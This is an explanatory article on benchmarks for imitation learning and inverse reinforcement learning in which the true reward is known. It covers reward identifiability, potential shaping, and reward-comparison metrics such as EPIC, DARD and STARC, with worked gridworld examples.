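# Benchmarks for imitation and inverse reinforcement learning in which the reward or the behaviour mode is known

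## What are imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning, and why test them where the answer is known?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recordings of an agent that already has it, such as a person driving a car or another program playing a game. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the same kind of recordings to infer what the agent was trying to achieve. Arora and Doshi's (2018) survey defines it as "modeling the preferences of another agent using its observed behavior". People use these methods when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify. For example, hardly any drivers could write down how to weigh speed against comfort, though most can demonstrate a good trip.

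Because nobody can write down what the driver valued, it is hard to check whether an inference about it is right. Researchers therefore also test their methods on artificial tasks for which they wrote the answer themselves.

### The vocabulary, on one small grid

An agent starts in one corner of a four-by-four board and has to reach the opposite corner by moving up, down, left or right. It loses one point for each step until it reaches the goal. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) teaches the basic algorithms on a gridworld with these rewards (the board size here is only for the arithmetic).

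Such a board is a Markov decision process, the standard formal model of step-by-step decisions. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, write it as $\langle S, A, T, r, \gamma \rangle$:

- $S$ is the set of states, here the sixteen cells.
- $A$ is the set of actions, here the four moves.
- $T$ is the transition rule, which gives the next state for each state and action. In many test worlds it involves chance, so that an agent that chooses "up" sometimes slips sideways.
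- $r$ is the reward function, a number for each state and action, here −1 or 0.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward the later it comes.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a shortest route across the board takes six moves and has a return of −4.69, while a route two moves longer has a return of −5.70. Reinforcement learning takes the reward as given and searches for the policy with the highest expected return. On a board this small, a computer can find that policy exactly by repeatedly updating each cell's value from those of its neighbours until the values stop changing.

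A demonstration is a recorded sequence of an agent's states and actions. Many papers call this agent the "expert". Gavenski and colleagues prefer "teacher" because the agent need not be skilled, and "demonstrator" has the same advantage.

### Two models of the demonstrator

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour. If a method assumes that the demonstrator acts perfectly, a single wasted step in the recording rules out the true reward. Most current methods instead assume that the demonstrator favours better options without always choosing them, and they usually formalise this in one of two ways.

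One puts the probability on whole trajectories $\tau$:

$$p(\tau) \propto \exp(\text{return}(\tau)).$$

On the board above, any given six-move route is then about 2.7 times as probable as any given eight-move route, because $e^{5.70-4.69} \approx 2.7$. Information theory justifies the formula when the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as road type or number of turns. Among all distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrator's average feature totals, the one with maximum entropy has this exponential form. Choosing it adds the fewest assumptions beyond the match.

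The other model, Boltzmann or softmax choice, puts the probability on single actions:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a)).$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and continuing from there, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. For an agent one cell from the goal that plays optimally afterwards, stepping into the goal has $Q = -1$ and stepping back has $Q = -2.71$. With $\beta = 1$ the agent is about 5.5 times as likely to step in as to step back, and with $\beta = 5$ it is more than 5,000 times as likely. With $\beta = 0$ the two actions are equally likely.

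Leaving discounting aside, the two models describe the same behaviour if moves always succeed and $Q$ is "soft", meaning that it adds a bonus for keeping later choices random. They differ when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent chooses between a certain return of −2 and a coin toss between 0 and −4. The expected returns are equal, so step-by-step softmax choice picks each option half the time. The trajectory formula, with each path's weight also multiplied by the probability of its chance events, gives the coin toss a weight of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + e^{-4}) \approx 0.51$ and the certain option $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$, so the modelled agent chooses the coin toss nearly four times in five. A method based on that formula would wrongly infer from an indifferent agent's choices that the agent dislikes the coin toss.

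### What the main methods take in and put out

Behavioural cloning learns a policy from pairs of states and demonstrated actions. It is ordinary supervised learning, with the state as the input and the action as the label, and it needs neither a reward nor access to the environment. Its weakness is that a small error can make the agent drift into states that the demonstrator never visited, where there is no training data, and further errors then accumulate.

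Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, learns a policy from demonstrations and from acting in the environment. It trains a discriminator to distinguish the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the learner's, and it trains the policy to fool the discriminator. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the discriminator is useless as a reward after perfect training, because it outputs 0.5 for every state and action.

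Their own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), has the same inputs and puts out a reward function as well as a policy. The trick is to force the discriminator into the form

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

so that $f$ still carries information when training ends. Fu and colleagues then split $f$ into a reward term and a correction term, because the raw $f$ mixes the reward with facts about the training environment.

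Maximum-entropy IRL (Ziebart et al., 2008) takes demonstrations, a model of the transitions and a list of features. It gives each feature a weight, choosing the weights that make the demonstrations most probable under the trajectory formula above. The inferred reward is the weighted sum of the features.

Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues developed in 2010, is designed for environments with random outcomes. It lets each choice depend only on what has happened so far, which removes the spurious preference for risky actions. In its basic tabular form, it takes demonstrations and the full transition table and returns a reward for each state, along with the matching softmax policy. The open-source library *IMITATION* (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022) includes it alongside behavioural cloning, GAIL and AIRL.

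Their library also covers learning from preference comparisons, which strictly speaking needs no demonstrations. The method takes pairs of short trajectory fragments, each pair labelled with the fragment judged better, and learns a reward function that tends to score the preferred fragments higher. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy on that reward.

### Why researchers hide a reward they already have

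Even when cloning yields a working policy, inferring a reward is useful because the reward can transfer to situations the expert never faced. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly after watching an expert do it. Cloning can teach it to turn right at a particular junction, but that doesn't help at a junction the expert never reached. A reward that favours high speed limits and few stop signs still works there. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, whose *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) contains some of the earliest IRL methods, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

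All of this depends on having inferred the right reward, and recorded human behaviour gives no direct way to check that. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto describe the driving data behind maximum-entropy IRL, which covered 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving in Pittsburgh. The researchers turned the data into about 13,000 trips and described them with 22 features of the road. Such data can be used to test how well the fitted reward predicts the drivers' routes, but they contain no record of what the drivers wanted.

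A wrong reward can fit the recordings perfectly, because a large set of reward functions can make the same observed policy optimal. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration. An error in the reward may come to light only after someone has used it in a changed environment.

A benchmark with a known reward closes this gap. The designer writes a reward function, obtains behaviour from an agent that pursues it, gives the learner only the demonstrations, and then uses the reward to score the result. Fu and colleagues did this for all their experiments. In the smallest, they drew random transition tables for worlds of 16 states and 4 actions and gave a reward of 1 for acting in one particular state. They could then plot the learned reward against the true one, after shifting both to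 the same average, and they report recovering the true reward exactly in worlds of this size.

Besides the reward, a designer may know the behaviour mode, which is one of several distinct goals or ways of acting. If the four-by-four board has goals in two different corners, an agent that heads for one corner in some episodes and the other in the rest has two modes. If the designer chose the goal before each episode, the mode of each whole demonstration is known. If the agent may switch goals partway through an episode, the designer needs a record of which goal was active at every step, called the mode sequence. Modes can also be known when the reward is not. When a person drives one route on request and then another, the demonstrations are labelled by route, but the driver's reward, including how much they dislike traffic lights, is still unknown.

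Researchers most often grade a learned policy by its return under the true reward. Gavenski and colleagues describe the usual scaling, in which a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator 1. In tests by Gleave and colleagues on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the random policy had a return of −356, the expert 2,408 and GAIL 2,126, so GAIL scores about 0.90. A policy can also score above 1. DAgger, a variant of cloning that keeps asking the demonstrator for corrections, reached 4,172 on a simulated running robot where the expert reached 3,465. This is odd for an imitation method, since the learner is evidently not doing what the demonstrator did.

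Grading the recovered reward is a stricter test, but it works only for methods that output a reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) does this on a gridworld by rescaling the recovered reward and comparing it with the true one. It also trains a new policy on the recovered reward, and that policy achieves as much return as one trained on the true reward.

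In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner may never recover the demonstrator's reward and still perform nearly as well under that reward. Their argument assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, with a weight vector $w$ of length at most 1. If $\mu(\pi)$ is the vector of expected discounted feature totals under policy $\pi$, then the expected return of $\pi$ is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. When the learner's totals lie within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's, their returns differ by at most $\|w\|\,\epsilon \le \epsilon$, whatever $w$ is. A high return is therefore decent evidence that the learner's policy is good, but rather weak evidence that it has recovered the reward.

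Finally, a researcher can grade the mode sequence by comparing the goal the learner inferred at each step with the goal the designer recorded. A learner could do well on this while estimating each goal's reward poorly, or recover both goals accurately but get the time of the switch wrong.

### From five-by-five grids to borrowed simulators

Ng and Russell tried their algorithms on small problems whose rewards they had set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a later re-implementation by Shaz-5, describes two of them. One is a five-by-five grid where the agent travels from the lower-left corner to the upper-right and each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction. The other is mountain car, in which a car too weak to climb straight out of a valley has to rock back and forth to build up momentum. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient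 Methods* (2012) uses larger grids, of ten by ten cells, and a reward made of five random features with random weights. The score is the performance of the policy that is optimal for the recovered reward.

Grids became too simple for methods built on neural networks, so researchers adopted the test suites of reinforcement learning, chiefly OpenAI Gym and the physics simulator MuJoCo. Every task in these suites comes with a reward function, so a researcher can train an agent on it, record the agent's behaviour as demonstrations and hide the reward, without building a new environment. Gavenski and colleagues counted 66 environments in the imitation literature and found that six of them made up more than 80% of all uses: Walker-2D, Hopper, HalfCheetah, CartPole, MountainCar and a simulated robot arm. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses five of those six, with demonstrations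 from an agent trained on the built-in reward. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (2022) still checks its recovered rewards on a small grid before comparing methods on MountainCar.

But those borrowed rewards were written to train agents, and a reward that trains an agent well may be a poor test of whether a learner can infer it. Gavenski and colleagues worry that in all of the six popular environments except the robot arm, a learner can do well without understanding the task, by returning to states from the demonstrations and repeating what it saw there.

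## When does a learned reward count as the true one?

A benchmark designer who knows the true reward still needs a rule for deciding whether a learner has found it. Comparing the two reward functions value by value doesn't work, because many rewards fit the same behaviour and a learned reward can be correct even if its values are quite different from the true ones.

### How much the behaviour leaves open

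Ng and Russell's early paper contains an exact test for whether a reward explains a policy. As Dong and Wang (2024), in *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it, a deterministic policy $\pi$ is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$,

$$(P^{\pi} - P^{a})(I - \gamma P^{\pi})^{-1} R \succeq 0.$$

Here $R$ lists the reward of each state, $P^a$ contains the transition probabilities for action $a$, and $P^\pi$ contains those for an agent that follows the policy. The product $(I - \gamma P^{\pi})^{-1} R$ gives the value of each state, which is the agent's expected return from that state. So the inequality requires that switching to a different action never raises the average value of the next state.

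Like the all-zero reward, any reward that is the same in every state passes this test for every policy. Because the right-hand side is 0, multiplying a passing reward by a positive number or adding two passing rewards gives another passing reward. To choose among the passing rewards, Ng and Russell's method looks for one with a large gap between the best action and the next best, and it penalises large reward values. This is a sensible way to get a single answer, but the demonstrations are not evidence that the demonstrator's own reward had a large gap.

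A softmax demonstrator gives away more. A reward of zero would make it act at random, so any steady preference in the recordings rules zero out. The scale of the reward also becomes visible, provided that the learner knows $\beta$, since doubling the reward and doubling $\beta$ have the same effect on the choices. Plenty still remains open. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a result by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch. Suppose that the learner knows the softmax policy exactly, as if from unlimited demonstrations. Pick any number $v(s)$ for each state. Then the reward

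$$r(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

produces exactly that policy. On a board of sixteen cells the learner has sixteen free numbers, and more demonstrations of the same kind do nothing to fix them.

### Changes that leave the optimal policy alone

The free part of that formula is a form of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential, and replace $R$ with

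$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Shaping gives the agent a bonus for entering a state with a high potential and takes the bonus away when the agent leaves. Over a trajectory of $T$ steps, the discounted shaping rewards cancel except for $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the task never ends, the first term goes to zero. The second depends only on the starting state, which the agent can't influence, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount.

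In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call two rewards equivalent if potential shaping and multiplication by a positive constant turn one into the other. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies for any transition rule and starting states. Ng, Harada and Russell proved a converse: adding any term other than a potential-shaping term changes the optimal policies for some reward and some transition rule.

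Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step is also potential shaping, with potential $\Phi = c/(\gamma-1)$ in every state, but only in tasks that never end. If an episode can stop, the agent can change the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ by choosing when to stop, so a bonus of 1 per step gives it a reason to prolong the episode. To guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy in such tasks, the potential must be 0 in every final state, and a constant shift breaks that rule.

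One more change to the reward is harmless, but only in a given environment. Suppose that "up" slips sideways one time in five. Every policy has the same expected return whether the agent gets 1 for each attempt or 1.25 for each successful attempt and nothing for a slip. If slips become more common, the two rewards are no longer equivalent. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, call replacing one such reward with the other $S'$-redistribution. They use a theorem that, in a given environment, two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when potential shaping, positive scaling and $S'$-redistribution turn one into the other.

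### Three states in a line

A world with three states, 0, 1 and 2, illustrates how this goes wrong. The agent starts at 0. The action "right" moves it to the next state, and "up" leaves it where it is. Entering state 2 gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. All other rewards are 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going right twice has a return of $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, the highest possible.

Shaping the reward with $\Phi = (0, 5, 0)$ gives a reward $R'$ under which the move from 0 to 1 earns $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ and the move from 1 to 2 earns $1 - 5 = -4$. The agent now loses points for finishing, but going right twice is still worth $4.5 + 0.9 \times (-4) = 0.9$. Waiting earns 0 at state 0 and −0.5 at state 1, and a pause lowers the agent's return by exactly as much as it does under the true reward (0.09 at state 0 and 0.1 at state 1). A learner that outputs $R'$ has therefore found a reward equivalent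 to the true one.

Problems start when the learner represents $R'$ as a function of state and action only, as many methods do. The four table entries that matter are then 4.5 for "right" and 0 for "up" at state 0, and −4 for "right" and −0.5 for "up" at state 1. Each action has only one possible outcome here, so the table loses no information, and the best plan is still to go right twice.

The dynamics then change so that "right" at state 0 leaves the agent where it is and "up" takes it to state 1. The learned reward for "right" is still 4.5. Choosing "right" forever now has a learned return of $4.5/(1-0.9) = 45$, while going up and then finishing the task has a learned return of $0 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.6$. An agent that optimises the learned reward therefore never leaves state 0, and its true return falls from 0.9 to 0, although 0.9 is still achievable.

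If the learner had kept the next state in the table, the change would have done no harm, because the reward would be 0 for staying in state 0 and 4.5 for reaching state 1, whichever button was pressed. Dropping the next state is an $S'$-redistribution, so it is safe only while the transitions stay the same. AIRL's correction term is meant to address this problem.

### Comparing the numbers

The simplest score is the correlation between the learned and the true reward over a sample of transitions. Scale and constant shifts don't affect it, but shaping can make it misleading. On the two transitions the demonstrator makes in the three-state world, the true rewards are 0 and 1 and the shaped ones are 4.5 and −4. The correlation is −1, the worst possible score, even though the shaped reward is equivalent to the true one.

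The $L_2$ distance between the two lists of numbers is worse, since it is also sensitive to scale. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward and a large positive multiple of it can be arbitrarily far apart even though they rank all policies the same way. A tiny reward and its negative are very close together but rank policies in opposite order.

Correlating the returns of whole episodes is better, because shaping mostly cancels along an episode. If all episodes have the same length, start and end, shaping adds the same constant to every return and the correlation does not change. If the starts vary, the correlation can change, and Gleave and colleagues show that a suitable potential can push the score to almost any value. For a point that moves along a line towards a target, they compared a reward given only near the target with a shaped version of the same reward. The return-based distance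 between the two was 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, but should have been 0.

### Acting on the learned reward

Another approach is to ignore the numbers and look at what the learned reward makes an agent do. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward $R$, and $\hat R$ is the learned reward, the expected value difference (EVD) is

$$\text{EVD} = J_R(\pi^*_{R}) - J_R(\pi^*_{\hat R}),$$

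where $\pi^*$ marks the optimal policy for each reward. Some papers call it regret. Harmless changes to the reward drop out without any special treatment, because they don't affect the optimal policy. In a gridworld a computer can find both policies exactly, so the score contains no training noise. It does need a rule for ties: if the learned reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, and in the three-state world the EVD can be anything from 0 to 0.9 depending on which one the solver happens to return.

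The main weakness of EVD is that it compares rewards in only one environment. In the three-state world, the EVD of the state-action table is 0 before the change and 0.9 after it. Gleave and colleagues give an example in which the layout stays the same and only the dynamics change. On a three-by-three grid, two rewards, Path and Cliff, have the same optimal policy if moves always succeed. If moves can slip, the optimal policies differ, because the best policy for Cliff accepts a penalty of 1 to stay away from a drop with a penalty of 4. EVD computed on the non-slippery grid would not distinguish the two rewards.

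In larger environments nobody can compute the optimal policy, so researchers train a fresh policy on the learned reward with reinforcement learning and measure that policy's return under the true reward. This takes a lot of computation, and a bad result can mean either that the reward is bad or that the training run went wrong. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) also criticise this ambiguity in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*.

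Both problems appear in a maze experiment by Gleave and colleagues, in which a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They trained policies on the true reward and several learned ones, both in the original maze and in a variant with the wall moved. Returns are negative, and closer to zero is better. In the variant, policies trained on the true reward averaged −6.59 over nine runs, while those trained on a reward learned from preference comparisons averaged −5.04. No policy can beat the optimal policy for the true reward, so training on the true reward must have fallen well short of it. An EVD estimated from these runs would be negative.

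AIRL's score depends on whether it comes from the policy trained alongside the reward or from a new policy trained on the finished reward. In the original maze, the policy trained alongside the reward reached −5.43 with a state-only reward and −5.05 with a state-action reward, about as good as training on the true reward (−5.19). New policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards in the same maze reached −27.3 and −30.7. The researchers suggest that the learned rewards were reasonable on the transitions that AIRL's own policy made and wrong elsewhere.

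### Distances that discount equivalent rewards

The remaining option is to compare the rewards directly after removing the differences that don't matter. Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which Gleave and colleagues introduced, does this in three steps.

1. Choose a distribution over states, a distribution over actions, and a "coverage" distribution over the transitions on which to compare the rewards.
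2. Let $m(x)$ be the mean reward for taking a random action in state $x$ and landing in a random state, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over the chosen distribution of states. Convert each reward to the canonical form
$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar m.$$
3. Compute the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over the coverage transitions, and report $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

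The averages in step 2 cancel the potentials of $s$ and $s'$. In the three-state world, with all states equally likely, the move from 0 to 1 has the canonical value $4.5 - 2.85 - 1.83 - 0.05 = -0.23$ under $R'$. The value is the same under the true reward, $0 + 0.30 - 0.33 - 0.20 = -0.23$. The correlation in step 3 removes scale, so equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, and the maximum distance is 1. EPIC is a pseudometric, a distance that may be zero between two different objects. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls this property "ideal for identifying equivalent reward functions".

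EPIC also comes with a guarantee. The true return lost by optimising the learned reward is at most

$$16K\,\|R\|_2\,(1-\gamma)^{-1} D_{\text{EPIC}},$$

where $K$ measures how badly the coverage distribution under-represents the transitions that the two optimal policies make. $K$ is at least 1, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the multiplier is at least 160 times the size of the reward. The bound therefore says little unless the distance is tiny. In practice the distance did better than the bound would suggest. In the maze, with a randomly acting policy as coverage, the two learned rewards with near-expert policies had EPIC distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true reward, and the two AIRL rewards had 0.57 and 0.78.

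The first of at least three objections to EPIC comes from its own paper. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. With coverage from a random policy, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017, lower than that of any of the learned rewards, yet policies trained on it scored −30.4. The random policy hardly ever reached the spot, so the comparison missed the difference. Coverage that mixed random with expert behaviour raised the distance to 0.40. Any test that treats the reward as a black box has this problem, but it still means that the reliability of an EPIC score depends on the coverage used to compute it.

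Wulfe and colleagues object to step 2. It pairs states at random, so it needs the reward for transitions that cannot happen. Their example is a home robot that teleports across a room. A hand-written reward has a definite value there, but a neural network that has never seen anything similar will output something arbitrary. Even in the three-state world, five of the nine state pairs never occur. Their alternative, Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws next states from a model of the environment:

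$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m_T(s') - m_T(s) - \gamma\, n_T(s,s'),$$

where $m_T(x)$ is the mean reward for a random action in state $x$ when the model supplies the next state, and $n_T(s,s')$ is the mean reward for moving by a random action from a possible successor of $s$ to a possible successor of $s'$. The second of those successors need not be reachable from the first, so some slightly unrealistic transitions remain. In a navigation task with several agents and a robot-arm task, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did. The price is that somebody has to supply or learn a transition model, and that the result assumes the dynamics won't change much between training and use.

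EPIC's regret bound depends on the size of the reward function, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies have nearly the same return. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC gives no bound on regret relative to the gap between those returns, which is what matters in practice. They also find pairs of rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment but still have a positive EPIC distance. DARD has no published regret bound, and they show that rewards for impossible transitions can affect DARD as well as EPIC.

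Their own family of distances, called standardised reward comparison (STARC), removes $S'$-redistribution as well as shaping. One version fixes any policy $\pi$, such as acting at random, computes the value $V^\pi(s)$ of each state under the reward in question, and replaces the reward with

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\right].$$

To compare two rewards, first compute for each one how much better action $a$ is than a fixed policy's usual behaviour in the same state. Dividing each result by its size removes scale, and the score is an ordinary distance between the two standardised rewards. It is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also prove that the score bounds the worst-case regret from above and below, so a small score is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case regret.

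In a test using 49,152 pairs of rewards on random worlds with 32 states and 4 actions, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance above with the same norms. The gain is modest, and the choice of norms can matter far more. With a different pair of norms, the correlation for EPIC's canonical form fell to 0.052.

The guarantees apply to finite worlds where the distance can be computed exactly. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous states, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate it from samples. They estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, which should be at distance 0, compared with 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the reversed one. The order is right, so the estimate can rank candidate rewards, but a researcher could not tell from a single value whether a learned reward is equivalent to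 the true one.

The table below gives the scores for the state-action table from the three-state example. The STARC distance is halved so that it runs from 0 to 1, like EPIC, and all the scores weight states and actions equally.

| Score | Original world | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation over the four possible transitions | −0.76 | −0.76 |
| EVD | 0 | 0.9 |
| EPIC distance | 0.99 | 0.78 |
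| STARC distance | 0 | 0.90 |

EPIC rates the table as almost the opposite of the true reward, even in the world where it produces perfect behaviour, because EPIC counts the 4.5 that the table gives for pressing "right" wherever that leads. STARC is accurate in both worlds, but the evaluator has to specify which world to use. Skalse and colleagues do not regard this as a serious limitation, because an evaluator can plug in the transitions of the environment where the reward will be used. That works if the evaluator knows the environment. A STARC distance of 0 in the training world can occur alongside a total loss in the next one, so a benchmark meant to show that the learner has the right reward, and not merely one that works in the training world, should compute EVD or STARC in several worlds.

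### Watching more than one demonstrator

Watching the demonstrator in the changed world as well rules out the faulty table. There it presses "up" at state 0, which it would have no reason to do if the table were its reward. Rolland and colleagues express this idea as a condition that a computer can check. Two softmax demonstrators pursue the same state-action reward in worlds with transitions $T^1$ and $T^2$ and discount factors $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. Their policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix with one block row $[\,I - \gamma_1 T^1_a \;\; I - \gamma_2 T^2_a\,]$ for each action $a$ has rank $2|S| - 1$, where $|S|$ is the number of states.

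For the original and changed three-state worlds, the required rank is 5 but the actual rank is 4, treating state 2 as one the agent never leaves. The two demonstrators together rule out every potential that differs between states 0 and 1, including $(0,5,0)$. They don't determine the potential of state 2 relative to the other two, because a second environment helps only where it differs from the first, and state 1 works the same way in both.

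Small differences between demonstrators can be enough to recover the reward up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues did this on a grid of 100 cells with two demonstrators whose moves went astray with different probabilities, set by noise parameters of 0.4 and 0.2. They also did it with two demonstrators who moved on the same grid but discounted the future differently. Random transition tables with 18 states and 5 actions met the condition for recovering the reward in all 100 cases they tried.

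If part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does, as weather and market prices do, then no number of demonstrators can pin down the reward, even up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues built a windy grid with 400 states and found that the reward stayed ambiguous however many demonstrators they added. But any reward that fitted four demonstrators with different wind patterns also gave an optimal policy under any other wind pattern. Finding a reward that transfers in this way is a weaker goal than finding the true reward, but for many purposes it is the one people care about.

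Another way to identify the reward is to restrict its form. In a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity drifts at random, the condition for identifying an unrestricted reward failed badly (the rank was 552, but 799 was necessary). When the reward was restricted to a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, two demonstrators were enough to determine the weights exactly. This relies on the list of quantities being right.

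These results assume that the learner knows each demonstrator's policy and how random it is. The transition tables must also be accurate, since small errors can change the rank of a matrix. Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin for tables estimated from data. They admit that humans don't behave like their idealised demonstrators, and a wrong model of the demonstrator can invalidate the guarantee.

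In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) let the learner choose the environments, rather than having a benchmark designer choose them in advance. After watching the expert act in each environment, the learner picks the next one to identify the reward as quickly as possible. They report that this needs fewer demonstrations and gives rewards that are more robust to changes in the dynamics. The method requires an expert who is available on demand, which is easy to arrange when the expert is a program with a known reward.

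### "Reward recovery" in a 2026 paper

Current practice lags behind this theory. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) presents an IRL method, LFIRL, that avoids the usual alternation between updating the reward and updating a policy. LFIRL first fits a diffusion model to the demonstrations, so that the model can generate actions from noise. The model also estimates how an action's probability changes when the action changes slightly, and LFIRL uses this to reconstruct $Q$, and then the reward. Including the time to fit the diffusion model, LFIRL took between a third and three fifths as long as the fastest competing method.

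The ambiguity arises partway through LFIRL, because knowing how $Q$ changes with the action determines $Q$ only up to an unknown offset $b(s)$ for each state. When LFIRL converts $Q$ into a reward, that offset adds $b(s) - \gamma b(s')$, which is potential shaping with $\Phi = -b$. Chen and colleagues choose the offset by preferring small rewards and small offsets, and by setting $Q$ to zero in states where the task is over. Removing the offset made the results worse on every task they tried. Still, the demonstrations do not determine the offset, which comes mostly from the preference for small values.

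The comparison of LFIRL with AIRL measures reward recovery in three ways. The first, used for three mazes and a simulated kitchen, counts the successes or completed subtasks of a policy trained on the recovered reward and run in the original environment. The second, used for a block-pushing task and a robot hand that manipulates a pen, tests whether the reward can distinguish good trajectories from bad ones in a balanced set. The third, used for all six tasks, is the correlation between the recovered and the true reward on the same state-action samples. On this measure, LFIRL averages 0.77 (0.85 for rank correlation) and AIRL 0.66 (0.74).

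Shaping can distort the correlation between learned and true rewards. Two methods could recover equivalent rewards but get very different correlations because they choose the offset differently, so LFIRL's lead may partly reflect its choice of offset. Correlation is also a poor guide to success across mazes. From the smallest maze to the largest, LFIRL's correlation with the true reward rises slightly, from 0.83 to 0.84, while its success rate with default settings falls from 0.98 to 0.31. The learned reward may be wrong in a few places that matter a lot, or policy training may have failed in the largest maze. Training a policy on the true reward in that maze would help distinguish these explanations.

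Separating good trajectories from bad ones is an even looser test. A reward like Mirage would easily pass if none of the trajectories went near the wrong spot.

Chen and colleagues describe the recovered rewards as "stable and transferable", but they train and test each policy in the same environment, so the faulty table from the three-state world would have received a perfect success score. They could have checked transfer with little effort by moving a wall in one of the mazes and training again, as Gleave and colleagues had done in a similar maze six years earlier.

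## What lets a test domain tell good algorithms from bad ones?

A scoring rule is useful only in a domain where good and bad algorithms get different scores. Some domains are so easy that almost every method scores well. In others, something unrelated to the demonstrator's choices, such as when an episode ends, reveals the reward, and a method that exploits this can outscore one that learns from the demonstrator.

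### When finding the goal is enough

*On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin, 2012) compares three IRL methods. Maximum likelihood looks for the reward that makes the demonstrated actions most probable under softmax choice. Policy matching fits the learner's policy to the demonstrator's by least squares, and the multiplicative weights algorithm matches feature totals. Preliminary gridworld tests didn't help much in choosing between them. Many researchers fill grids with random rewards, and Ratia and colleagues noticed that an algorithm then only has to find the goal to do well.

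For example, suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best cell has a reward of 1, the agent may stand still, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.95$. Standing on the best cell forever gives a discounted return of $1/(1-0.95) = 20$. A learner that knows only where that cell is, and starts five moves away, gets at least $0.95^5 \times 20 \approx 15.5$, even if it earns nothing on the way. A learner that also recovered every other cell's reward perfectly could get at most 4.5 more.

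Ratia and colleagues replaced the random grids with two structured ones. In the narrow passage problem, one corner has a slightly higher reward than the rest of the grid, and the agent must walk along a thin strip beside a pit to reach it. In the path problem, only the goal and the cells along certain paths to it have any reward, so the agent gets none when it steps off a path.

The structured domains separated the algorithms less than one might expect. On the narrow passage, where the expert's return was 0.996, all three methods scored above 0.95, with maximum likelihood at 0.987. On the path problem, all three nearly matched the expert. Clear differences appeared only when Ratia and colleagues replaced a compute-intensive gradient calculation with a crude one-step approximation. Maximum likelihood's performance hardly changed, while multiplicative weights no longer found a sensible policy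 on the narrow passage or a good one on the path problem. They give no scores for the random grids, so it's hard to say how much the new domains improved on them.

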